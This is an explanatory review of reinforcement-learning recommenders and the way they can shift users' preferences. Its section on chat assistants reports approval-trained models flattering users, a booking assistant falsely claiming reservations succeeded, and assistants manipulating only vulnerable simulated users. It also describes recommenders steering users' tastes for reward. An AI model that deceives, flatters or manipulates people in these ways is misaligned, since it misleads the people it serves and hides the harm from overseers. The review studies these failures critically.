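*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in February 2019) described a policy-based recommender at YouTube. The recommender chose candidates from millions of videos, and a separate model ranked them. Videos that the user didn't click on received no reward. For clicked videos, the system added up rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours, so its "long-term" reward covered roughly the rest of the day.

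The system had to learn from videos that earlier versions of YouTube's software had chosen, and a simple simulation shows why this is difficult. Ten items earn rewards from 1 to 10, but the old system shows the worst item most often and the best one least often. A learner that ignores the old system's bias ends up showing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best item gets 4.5% of the recommendations, while each of the two middle items gets 13.6%. YouTube's correction multiplies each observation by the new policy's probability of choosing the item, divided by the old system's probability. With this correction, the learner settles on the best item.

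YouTube shows several videos at once, and there are far too many possible lists to learn about each one, so the team assumed that a user interacts with at most one video in a list and that a video's expected reward doesn't depend on the other videos in the list. If the software fills a list by drawing *K* times, a video with probability *π* on each draw appears with probability 1 − (1 − *π*)<sup>*K*</sup>. With 16 draws, a video with a 20% chance on each draw appears 97% of the time. The training therefore stops promoting a video once it is likely to make the list, which leaves room for others.

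In live tests, adding some randomly chosen candidates and learning from the results raised viewing time by 0.07%. The correction for old data had no significant effect on viewing time but increased the number of videos watched by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that users enjoyed themselves more. The adjustment for lists then raised viewing time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16%. The team counted this as an improvement too, although neither viewing time nor the number of videos watched can establish that people enjoyed YouTube more.

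The value-based system was SlateQ, which Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested on YouTube's homepage. A slate is a list of recommendations, and there are 1,140 ways to pick three videos from just 20. SlateQ avoids learning about whole lists by assuming that a user picks one video or none, and that both the reward and the user's next state depend only on that pick. The value of a list *A* is then

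$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\, \bar{Q}(s,i)$$

*P* is the probability that the user picks video *i*, which can come from a logit model, and *Q̄* is the long-run engagement expected if they do. The first assumption suits YouTube, where people play one video at a time. The second is less plausible because, as Ie and colleagues concede, a thumbnail may make someone curious even if they don't click on it. A page of lurid thumbnails might also put people off coming back, and SlateQ could not learn that the thumbnails were the cause.

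For three weeks, a small share of YouTube's users got lists ranked by long-run value instead of immediate engagement. They spent significantly more time watching, though the paper shows the increase only in a graph, without exact figures. Ie and colleagues also simulated users who did not follow the choice model that SlateQ assumes, but looked down the list from the top and stopped at something they liked. Versions of SlateQ still beat random lists by 4.1% to 4.8%, while a recommender that considered only the immediate response beat them by 2.3%.

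### Rewards for coming back

Kuaishou's system uses the time until the user's next visit as its main reward and is trained to minimize the discounted sum of these gaps. At each request, its action is to set eight value-model weights, for predictions such as likes, follows and long views. Instagram's team instead uses experiments to look for one good set of weights.

After about 100 days, users with this system opened the app 0.45% more often than users whose weights came from a standard search method. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. Cai and colleagues found the reward hard to learn from because it arrives hours or days late and depends on weekends and news events. They trained separate policies for very active and less active users so that the very active ones would not dominate the learning.

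Kuaishou has since replaced much of its chain of retrieval and ranking models with a single model called OneRec. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the first version, in which the reward came from a second model that predicts how users will respond. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) object that such training makes a recommender agree with the reward model instead of increasing long-term reward.

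The second version, in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), learns from users' actual responses. It compares the time someone spent on a video with the time they usually spend on videos of similar length. The top quarter of responses get a reward of +1, a "dislike" gets −1 and everything else gets 0. The system rewards each video separately. Kuaishou's engineers justify this reward by saying that playing time correlates closely with total time in the app and with continued use over seven days.

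In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Pinterest engineers Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) defined the ideal objective as a discounted sum of return visits. They didn't maximise it directly because returns are rare, delayed and hard to trace to any one recommendation. Instead, they looked for same-day behaviour that predicts returns, using a sample of people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of such people go on to use it at least three days a week for the next two weeks.

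Saving pins (Pinterest's posts) and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change. Clicking on many pins also seemed to predict it, but that relationship turned negative once the team allowed for how many pins each person had seen. The team trained their ordinary ranking model to predict the more promising behaviours and added those predictions to the ranking score. According to *GenRec* (2026), Netflix's recommender similarly gives more weight in training to the kinds of viewing that go with long-term satisfaction, because this is easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning.

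Two other projects reward particular kinds of return. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) rewards lasting relationships between Kuaishou's viewers and creators. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trains Pinterest's model to favour pins that people will save and look at again. The main results from all these live tests are small:

| System | Test | Change |
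|---|---|---|
| Viewer–creator relationships, Kuaishou (*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value*) | Two months, 20% of users | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| First OneRec, with a reward model choosing among its outputs (*OneRec Technical Report*) | One week, 5% of traffic | Time in app +0.54%, or +1.24% in the Lite app |
| Second OneRec, compared with the first (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*) | Live test | Time in app +0.227%, or +0.353% in the Lite app |
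| Rewards for deeper sessions, Pinterest (Wang and colleagues) | Three to four weeks, 1.5% of traffic | Visits with a meaningful action +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% |
| Return visits to saved pins, Pinterest (*Save, Revisit, Retain*) | Two months, about 12 million users per group | Clicks on saved pins when revisited +0.95% to +1.42% |

Each system was compared with a different baseline, so the figures don't show which method works best. On platforms this large, tiny differences are statistically reliable, though companies can exaggerate their size. Kuaishou's engineers write that a 0.02% gain in retention reflects millions of additional active users, but 0.02% of the app's 400 million daily users is 80,000 people.

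Averages can also hide a new reward's harm to some users. Pinterest's team penalised pins that users opened and closed within a second. The overall figures improved, but less active users came back less often. The team had assumed that a quick exit meant the same thing for everybody. It cut the limit to half a second for less active users, and the decline did not recur.

### Longer horizons as a cure for clickbait

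Many engineers respond to criticism of engagement by blaming the short period over which platforms measure it. A misleading title gets a click today but loses the platform some trust, so a system that measures engagement over the following months should learn to avoid such titles. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on this from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

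Facebook once applied fewer of its quality rules, including those against clickbait and pages full of adverts, to the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. Facebook also found that sending only relevant notifications reduced time spent at first but increased it after a year.

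The experts agreed that such reversals are rare outside a few areas, such as content quality. They also thought that published work exaggerates how common they are, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. A longer horizon would therefore leave most decisions unchanged, but it would change some of those about clickbait, as the engineers claim.

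However, the horizon has to be long enough to capture the effect. YouTube's horizon of 4 to 10 hours could not have captured an effect that took three months to appear. The experts estimated that when a social media platform changes its ranking, it takes about a month for half of the eventual effect on daily use to appear. If the effect builds up smoothly, a one-week test will detect only about 15% of it.

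Kuaishou's discount factor of 0.95 gives half as much weight to a user's return to the app about 14 visits later as to an immediate one. For someone who opens the app five times a day, 14 visits take less than three days. The algorithm could still learn from a slow loss of trust if each bad clip slightly delayed the next few visits, but such a small delay would be hard to detect among the effects of weekends and news.

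A return visit doesn't prove that the last visit was worthwhile, even if it is measured perfectly. Hunt worried that Netflix couldn't tell from people's watching whether they found it valuable or were addicted, and the same problem applies to return visits.

### One number and one summary

The decision process requires a single reward, so designers have to decide how much each kind of response counts. In Kuaishou's retention system, the reward for the immediate response adds seconds of watch time to the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so a follow counts the same as one more second of video. In the music recommender that Matveev and colleagues built, a like counts as 1 and listening to a whole track counts as 0.1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025), Pinterest's engineers tried a reward based only on estimated revenue.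 Revenue rose, but user engagement generally fell.

User responses that are left out of the reward can rise or fall. The reward for OneRec's second version did not include comments. When the model learned only from videos that Kuaishou's older system had chosen, time in the app rose by 0.165% and comments fell by 5%. When it also learned from its own recommendations, comments rose by 6.4%.

Another simplification, the Markov assumption, is that the next response depends only on the current state and action. For this to hold, the state must contain everything about the person that is relevant to their response. Ie and colleagues argue that YouTube's existing data nearly meet this requirement, because engineers have spent years finding data that help predict responses. At Kuaishou, the state includes age, gender, location, statistics on past behaviour, and the user's responses to the videos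 in their last three requests. It leaves out other circumstances that could affect responses, such as an exam the next day or a resolution to use the phone less.

A summary of past responses also contains little about things the system has seldom shown. Luo and colleagues give this as the reason the Chinese platform had underestimated some viewers' interest in celebrities before the sleep campaign. Such a mistake can last a long time because it keeps the recommender from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

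### Users who plan around the feed

The decision process also models the user's reactions with transition probabilities that stay the same whatever policy the system follows. But people form ideas about how a feed works and act on them, as the Douyin users did when they skipped posts to train the algorithm.

Cen (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, used a custom music player in a laboratory to test whether people change their behavior based on how they think a recommender works. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons about 1.9 times as often as those told that it relied on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of them.

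A recommender will misread such behaviour. If someone who enjoys an occasional cooking clip skips the second one of the evening, the system records a failure and lowers its estimate of their interest in cooking. For a while the viewer gets the feed they wanted, even though the estimate is wrong.

Keeping an unwanted topic out of a feed takes continued effort. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran their own TikTok accounts and tried to remove particular topics from the feeds. Marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but TikTok places the option where users are unlikely to find it. Once the signals stopped, the unwanted topic dominated many of the feeds again.

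Some people also try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, for this reason. One motive is to help creators whose work they believe an algorithm suppresses. The paper proves that this can work in a simplified model where a recommender has learned too little about a minority's tastes and shows everyone popular items. If enough of the majority exaggerate their interest in a niche item, the system starts recommending it to the people who would love it. If they exaggerate too much, the system treats them as fans of the item too and gives them worse recommendations.

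The platform can gain from this protest, since the protesters engage more than they otherwise would. Fedorova and colleagues model this as a game between users and the recommender, in which people can respond to the policy as well as to the video in front of them. Frequent retraining can also account for gradual changes in behavior, because the system keeps learning from what people now do, but logs from the old policy may still give a poor forecast of how people will respond to a new one.

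### Chat assistants trained on approval

A chat assistant fits the same framework. The state is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the reward is a measure of approval. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant's replies score higher. People usually make these choices, like clicks, before they know whether the advice was any good.

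On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had released the update because users in an A/B test seemed to like it, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

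OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. When it trained GPT-5, released that August, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. It reported that sycophantic replies were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Many people complained about losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. It wasn't clear from the complaints whether people missed the flattery or something else about the model.

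In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on ratings from simulated users played by another language model. A booking assistant learned to claim that it had made reservations when the booking system had failed. In other settings, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, and the assistants learned to manipulate those users while treating the rest normally, which an average over all users could easily hide.

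Adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad replies both helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The simulated users were designed to give harmful replies high ratings, so the experiments show what training can produce when such users exist but don't measure how common they are.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later tested flattery on 1,604 real people. Those who got flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies more highly and were more willing to use the assistant again. If they did return more often, rewarding the assistant for return visits would encourage flattery, even though the same reward tends to discourage clickbait.

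As a remedy, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RLHS* to collect the rating after the person has seen the results of the advice. In their experiments, a language model simulated these results, and assistants trained on the later ratings misled people less and helped them more than assistants trained on immediate ones. For the method to work on real advice, the simulation would have to predict the consequences fairly accurately.

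## Preferences that change with exposure, and simulated users

Recommendations can change what people want, which is called a preference shift. A later rating, click or return visit may therefore partly reflect the system's own influence. Asking people to rate advice after they have seen its results assumes that they still want what they wanted at the start. A user model with fixed preferences can't represent a preference shift, so every change in behaviour is used to refine the estimate of a taste the person already had.

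In the Chinese platform's bedtime campaign, for example, the researchers concluded that the reminders had revealed an existing appetite for celebrity videos, but the logs could have looked much the same if the reminders had created it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) explain in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that when an algorithm keeps learning from people who are responding to it, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, the users have changed, or it has led them to behave in ways that raise its score.

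### Three models of changing taste

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) expresses three effects from psychology as equations. In each, the vector *π<sub>t</sub>* represents the user's preferences at step *t*, and the vector *v<sub>t</sub>* represents the item shown. The user's rating *r<sub>t</sub>* is the dot product of these vectors plus random noise. The parameter *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how fast preferences change.

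Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Each showing moves the user's preferences part of the way towards the item, whatever the user thought of it:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t)$$

For operant conditioning, the model compares the rating with what the user had come to expect, *r̄<sub>t</sub>*, an average of past ratings in which recent ones count most:

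$$s_t = \arctan(r_t - \bar{r}_t)$$

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(s_t)\,v_t - \pi_t\big)$$

A pleasant surprise moves preferences towards the item, and a disappointment moves them towards its opposite. (The paper's formula reverses this subtraction, which contradicts its description.) The arctangent limits the effect of extreme surprises.

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of satisfaction to return to its usual level. Preferences drift back to a fixed baseline, *π̄*:

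$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(\bar{\pi} - \pi_t)$$

Suppose an app shows the same kind of sports clip three times, with *v* = 1, to a viewer whose preference for sport is 0.4. A *γ* of 0.5, much higher than Curmei and colleagues used, makes the differences appear quickly. For operant conditioning, the table shows two viewers, one used to dull clips and the other to excellent ones. Each viewer's expectation moves halfway to each new rating.

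| Showings | Mere exposure | Operant conditioning, expecting 0 | Operant conditioning, expecting 0.8 | Hedonic adaptation, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.59 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.63 | −0.31 | 0.05 |

Designers who believed in mere exposure would have the app keep showing sport, expecting the viewer to grow to like it. Under operant conditioning, viewers respond worse to the same clips the more they expected from them, so the app's choice should depend on what the viewer saw before. Under hedonic adaptation, the choice makes no difference, because the viewer's preference would have fallen to 0.05 even if the app had shown cookery.

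The models' predictions also differ over longer periods. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating. Under the mere-exposure model, the user's tastes settled on a single item. Under the operant-conditioning model, they moved in cycles. Enthusiasm grew until expectations caught up with it, then slight disappointment led to a decline into boredom, and eventually something else caught the user's interest. The researchers know of no psychological evidence for such cycles. They propose looking for them in data from a working recommender, but did not do so themselves.

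Laboratory evidence from people supports each effect, though most of it comes from short sessions. In one experiment, people rated the proportions of invented products shown in pictures, and their ratings rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each showing. The gain was only 0.03 points when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. For hedonic adaptation, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. That result doesn't quite match the equation, in which preferences move towards the baseline at the same speed whatever is playing.

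The evidence for operant conditioning is the least direct. Behaviourists described what people do, so it takes an extra assumption to treat the effect as a change in preference. In the example closest to recommendation, the experimenter gave one of two online shops better prices or delivery, and many shoppers chose that shop. They might have done so without any change in taste.

Curmei and colleagues also used the mere-exposure model to test how platforms judge recommenders. They built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. It did worse than a standard method when tastes were fixed, but when tastes could change, it beat that method on both engagement and the variety of items consumed, because it kept pushing people from one taste to the next. A company that tracked those two measures would conclude that it was serving its users better.

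### How a system can gain by changing people

A recommender rewarded for future engagement can increase its reward by finding better items for a person's present tastes, or by moving the person towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why some tastes lead to more engagement than others. There may be more content to suit them, or people who hold them may feel more strongly.

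An app also gets more engagement when its viewers are predictable. Suppose a viewer picks between a clip worth 1 to them and a clip worth 0, following the logit formula with both values multiplied by a number *β*. The viewer picks the better clip 73% of the time if *β* is 1 and 98% of the time if *β* is 4. An app that could lead viewers to a subject on which their *β* is 4 would therefore get more engagement without improving its clips. Nobody at the company would need to intend this, because a learning algorithm keeps whatever sequence of recommendations has earned the most reward.

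Carroll and colleagues built simulated users with this property. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, most users began near the same point, and *β* peaked at two other points. Users also tended to adopt tastes that they expected to be easy to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved the users' tastes into one small region, and a recommender that considered only the next response did the same to a lesser degree.

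The researchers propose that a company estimate such shifts before it launches a new recommender. It would first train a neural network on past records to infer each user's current preferences from what they were shown and what they chose. It would then simulate the new recommender's first list, the user's choice from it and the resulting change in preferences, and repeat this for as many steps as it wanted to forecast. The method requires a formula linking preferences to choices, but the network learns from the data how preferences change.

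To decide which changes are suspect, the researchers compare the user's forecast preferences with two others: those the user started with, and those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They call the second set "natural". The penalised recommender earns reward for choices that score well by all three. Over ten steps or so of simulated use, the results were:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
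|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised system had the highest engagement of the three, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty corrected this but cut engagement by 30%, to below that of the simplest recommender. The researchers call this loss slight, but it is large enough that few companies would adopt the penalty without outside pressure.

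The penalised system was trained to raise the scores in the last two columns, so their increase is unsurprising. The method also worked when the researchers trained the system on the learned model of users and tested it on the "true" simulated users, which is more encouraging. However, the learned model overestimated the total of the three scores for the unpenalised system, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the damage.

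### Which version of the person should count

The penalty treats a person's starting point as safe, which isn't always right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the decision process used in reinforcement learning so that the person's scoring of outcomes can change along the way. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates this at −100, but he would rate it at +100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. If the system scores each showing by Bob's opinion at the time, as a recommender trained on clicks does, two showings total 0 and three total +100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him.

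A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but it would also favour clickbait. The longer horizons that discourage clickbait give a system time to change people and benefit from the change.

The researchers compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the system should follow, and find a weakness in each:

| The system follows the judgement of | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can gain by changing the person |
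| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people change for the better |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
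| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as with no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A system that follows a person's initial wishes may still change them. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet, which would change his preferences, and would then keep him working as one while he was miserable.

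The mathematics doesn't determine which answer is right, because the same scores can describe different situations. Suppose Bob hated subtitled films until he had watched a few, and then loved them. The scores could be the same as before, yet many people would be glad that something had persuaded him to try them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive way to say what is best for someone whose preferences change. They take some comfort in people managing to help each other acceptably without one.

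### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin would distinguish Bob's two stories by his meta-preferences, meaning what he thinks about his own tastes. A person can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, as with a guilty pleasure, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. People also care about how their tastes change, and may welcome a change that comes from studying a subject but resent the same change if an advertiser caused it.

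They object that the penalty for unnatural shifts ignores all this. A recommender that preserved a person's dislike of mushrooms would serve them badly if they wanted to learn to like mushrooms. They also find the definition of "natural" inadequate. This criticism has some merit, because a feed of random videos is not much like life without a recommender.

Ashton and Franklin instead propose that a system should predict how an item would change a person and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. It could also tell people what it has inferred they like, such as musicals from the 1970s, so that they could correct it. They report no experiment testing the proposal, and asking before each item would be impractical on an app that shows people 400 videos a day. Asking occasionally about whole subjects would be easier, but the system would still have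 to predict how a subject will change a particular person, which is much harder than predicting a click. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a system might learn to change people's meta-preferences and so obtain consent for everything else.

### What has been observed in real users

None of the recommenders described so far in this section has interacted with a real user. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate users would lead to manipulation by a recommender trained with reinforcement learning, and that not every real service will resemble it. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful preference change recommenders cause in practice.

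The results of political opinion simulations depend heavily on their assumptions. In an earlier model by Wilbert Samuel Rossi and colleagues, one user repeatedly received articles from either extreme of a debate, and the user's opinions became more extreme. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulated many users of an endless video feed, with content from across the range of opinion. A population that began neutral tended to become polarised, but one that began polarised did not become more so, and promoting viral content reduced polarisation. Curmei and colleagues note that audits of real platforms haven't found effects as strong as the theoretical models predict.

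Evidence from people is narrower. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found that showing people a system's predicted rating pulled their own ratings towards it, though this may have changed their reports more than their tastes. In the experiment that paid people to use their phones less, phone use stayed lower after the payments stopped, so past use affects later demand. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, and found no significant change in political polarisation. These studies make it plausible that recommenders change habits and some tastes, but they don't show that a platform's algorithm has learned to make people easier to please.

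### Simulated users in place of people

Researchers use simulated users to train and test recommenders, partly because testing a manipulative recommender on the public would be wrong. Ordinary A/B tests are also slow and expensive, and past records don't show how people would have responded to items they never saw. Many recent simulators prompt a language model with a description of a person and their history, then have it choose from a list of items.

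Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, argue that such simulators produce believable single choices but don't get tired or bored. They give each simulated user three state variables between 0 and 1: cognitive reserve (*C*), emotional satisfaction (*E*) and self-congruence (*S*), or how well the content fits the user's idea of themselves. After each item, the software updates them:

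$$C_{t+1} = C_t + \alpha\left(\frac{\text{novelty}+\text{mismatch}}{2} - \frac{\text{load}+\text{repetition}}{2}\right)$$

$$E_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)E_t + \alpha\,\frac{\text{fit}+\text{novelty}\times\text{fit}+\text{popularity}}{3}$$

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)S_t + \alpha\,(\text{fit}-\text{conflict})$$

Fit is the similarity between the item and the user's profile, and mismatch is normally 1 minus fit. Load is the item's complexity, based on features such as text length. The update rate *α* is 0.35. Suppose all three states start at 0.5, and an item has a fit of 0.6, novelty of 0.8, load of 0.6, repetition of 0.2, popularity of 0.7 and conflict of 0.3. Cognitive reserve rises to 0.57, emotional satisfaction rises to 0.53 and self-congruence falls to 0.43.

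The researchers cite psychological work on curiosity, fatigue, social influence and the self to justify the components of their model, but admit that the forms of the equations are "computational choices" and not psychological laws. Some of these choices have odd consequences. For example, popularity accounts for a third of the target for emotional satisfaction, so a recommender trained to satisfy these simulated users could improve its score by showing everyone popular items.

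To measure conflict, the software computes a user's "ideal self" by averaging the items in their long-term history, and their "real self" by averaging the most recent ones. An item creates conflict if it resembles the real self more than the ideal self. If someone has watched gossip for years, wishes they hadn't, and has just started watching exercise videos, then by this formula gossip suits their ideal self and the exercise videos create the conflict. An average of past clicks can't reveal Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences.

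### How researchers check their simulators

Zhang and colleagues compared 500 simulated users with 500 people who used the same interface and recommender. The people clicked 30.0% of the time and the simulated users 29.6%. Without a memory of earlier items, the simulated rate fell to 27.8%, and removing the user profile too lowered it to 25.0%. The averages can match even if the simulator is wrong about most individuals. The researchers say the test doesn't show whether the simulator can predict satisfaction or pick the winner of a live A/B test.

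They also replayed the histories of 500 users of a film-rating site and asked several simulators to predict each decision. PsyBer-Agent was right 27.5% of the time. The next best, DyTA4Rec (2025), which models how behaviour changes over time, scored 25.4%, and three others scored between 12.8% and 21.2%. The correlation between how often PsyBer-Agent chose each item and how often real users did was only 0.31.

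Removing the three states made the simulator less accurate in a further test, so they seem to be useful for prediction. It is less clear whether they describe anything in people's minds, because the records contain clicks but not feelings. The team ran the real clicks through its own equations to produce "reference" states, then scored the simulator against them. The score therefore measures only the software's internal consistency. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the equations are wrong, this procedure may reinforce the error.

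In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) rely more on real choices and less on a theory of mental states. They turned records from eight fields, including films, books and news, into scenes, each with a user's history and a list of items. Language models then wrote out a decision process for each scene, covering what prompted the user, what they noticed and how they weighed the options. The team trained a small model on only the scenes that were much harder for a weak model than for a strong one, along with reasoning that led to the user's actual choice.

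In a pilot test with lists of five items, training a small model on real choices clearly improved its accuracy, although two larger models without this training still did better on news. Most public datasets don't record what else was on the user's screen, so Wei and colleagues filled the lists with other items, some random and some similar to the user's tastes. The test therefore partly measures how well a simulator can tell a real choice from the added items. The simulated user also has to choose something, so it can't show the boredom that PsyBer-Agent tries to model. And a model could predict the right choice for the wrong reason, for example by attributing the purchase of a cookery book to a love of cooking when the buyer needed a present.

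Both teams check mainly whether simulated users choose what real users chose. To study preference shifts, the simulated users' preferences must also change as real people's would under a different recommender, and choices recorded under the old one can't show whether they do. A company could test this by using the simulator to forecast how tastes will shift under two recommenders, running both on real users for some months, and comparing the results with the forecasts.

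### "Psychological motivation" as a change of category

Di, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SRSUPM*, set out to improve recommendations by detecting shifts in a user's "psychological motivation". They measure a shift from the category labels of the items:

$$\text{shift} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of the next item's categories already in the user's history}}{\text{number of the next item's categories}}$$

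If someone who has reviewed only Italian restaurants next reviews one labeled "restaurant" and "Thai", one of the two labels is new and the shift is 0.5. If they review a dentist instead, no labels overlap and the shift is 1, which the paper describes as a complete shift in motivation. The system sorts these scores into a few levels and learns a separate representation of the user for each level.

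The formula measures how unfamiliar the next item's categories are, which may not match whether the user's motive has changed. A person who buys a yoga mat, running shoes and then a cookbook may have wanted to get healthier throughout, and someone who buys the same perfume twice may have wanted it first for themselves and then as a gift. The score also depends on how finely the site labels its items and how much history the system has. A category the user tried once, 49 items ago, counts as familiar, so people with long histories tend to look more constant in their motives.

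SRSUPM improves prediction. On a dataset of beauty products, a standard recommender called SASRec included the user's next item in its top ten 8.6% of the time, and adding SRSUPM raised this to 10.4%. But SASRec doesn't use category labels, so a closer comparison is DIFF, which uses extra information about items and reached 9.8%.

The researchers' own tests cast further doubt on the role of motivation. When they removed the two components that use the shift score, the system still reached 9.6%, so more than half of the gain over SASRec came from other parts of the design. The same was true on their other two datasets, which covered sports goods and local businesses. Di and colleagues didn't ask users why they had chosen an item or compare the score with any other measure of motive. "Category novelty" would describe what they measured, and their accuracy results don't depend on interpreting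 it as motivation.

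## Designing for behaviour change: motivation, ability and prompts

Designers of apps that encourage study or exercise often start from a model that B. J. Fogg of Stanford University published in 2009. In its current form, on his website *Fogg Behavior Model*, a behaviour happens when motivation, ability and a prompt come together at the same moment. If it doesn't happen, at least one of the three is missing. Fogg shortens this to B = MAP.

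### The action line

Fogg draws the model as a chart, with motivation on the vertical axis and ability on the horizontal axis. A curve called the action line slopes down from left to right. Boldist, a marketing firm, explains that prompts succeed above the line and fail below it. When prompted, a highly motivated person will do something hard, and a person with little motivation will still do something easy.

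A designer can therefore get someone to act by raising their motivation or by making the task easier. Ability depends on the resource the person has least of, such as time, money or mental energy. The Behavioral Scientist's *The Fogg Behavior Model* compares these resources to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A tax form may be quick and free to file, but many people won't finish it if they can't understand it.

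The right prompt depends on what the person lacks. A "spark" is meant to motivate someone who could easily act but doesn't want to, a "facilitator" makes the task easier for someone who is willing but struggling, and a "signal" just reminds someone who is both willing and able.

The chart has no units, so an engineer who wants to use it has to invent a formula. In one simple version, a prompt works if motivation multiplied by ability exceeds 0.25, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a learner's motivation in the evening is 0.4. If their ability to fit in a 15-minute lesson is 0.5, the product is 0.20 and the prompt fails. If shortening the lesson to three minutes raises their ability to 0.8, the product is 0.32 and the prompt works.

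Fogg says the model applies to people of all ages and cultures. The model is hard to prove wrong, because a designer whose prompt fails can always conclude that motivation or ability was too low. A real test would measure both beforehand and predict who will respond. According to Fogg's website, more than 1,900 academic publications refer to the model, but that number measures its popularity rather than its accuracy.

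### The Hook cycle

Fogg's model describes a single moment. Nir Eyal, an entrepreneur who wrote *Hooked*, used it to describe how a product becomes a habit. Eyal's cycle, which Mind Tools (2024) calls "loosely based" on Fogg's model, has four steps: a trigger, an action, a variable reward and an investment.

The first triggers are external, such as an email or a notification, and later ones are internal. In a talk reported by SMU, a university in Singapore, Eyal described internal triggers as uncomfortable feelings, such as boredom or loneliness, that people want to escape. The variable reward is based on the idea of unpredictable reward schedules from animal psychology. In the investment step, users contribute something, such as data or effort, which gives them a reason to return.

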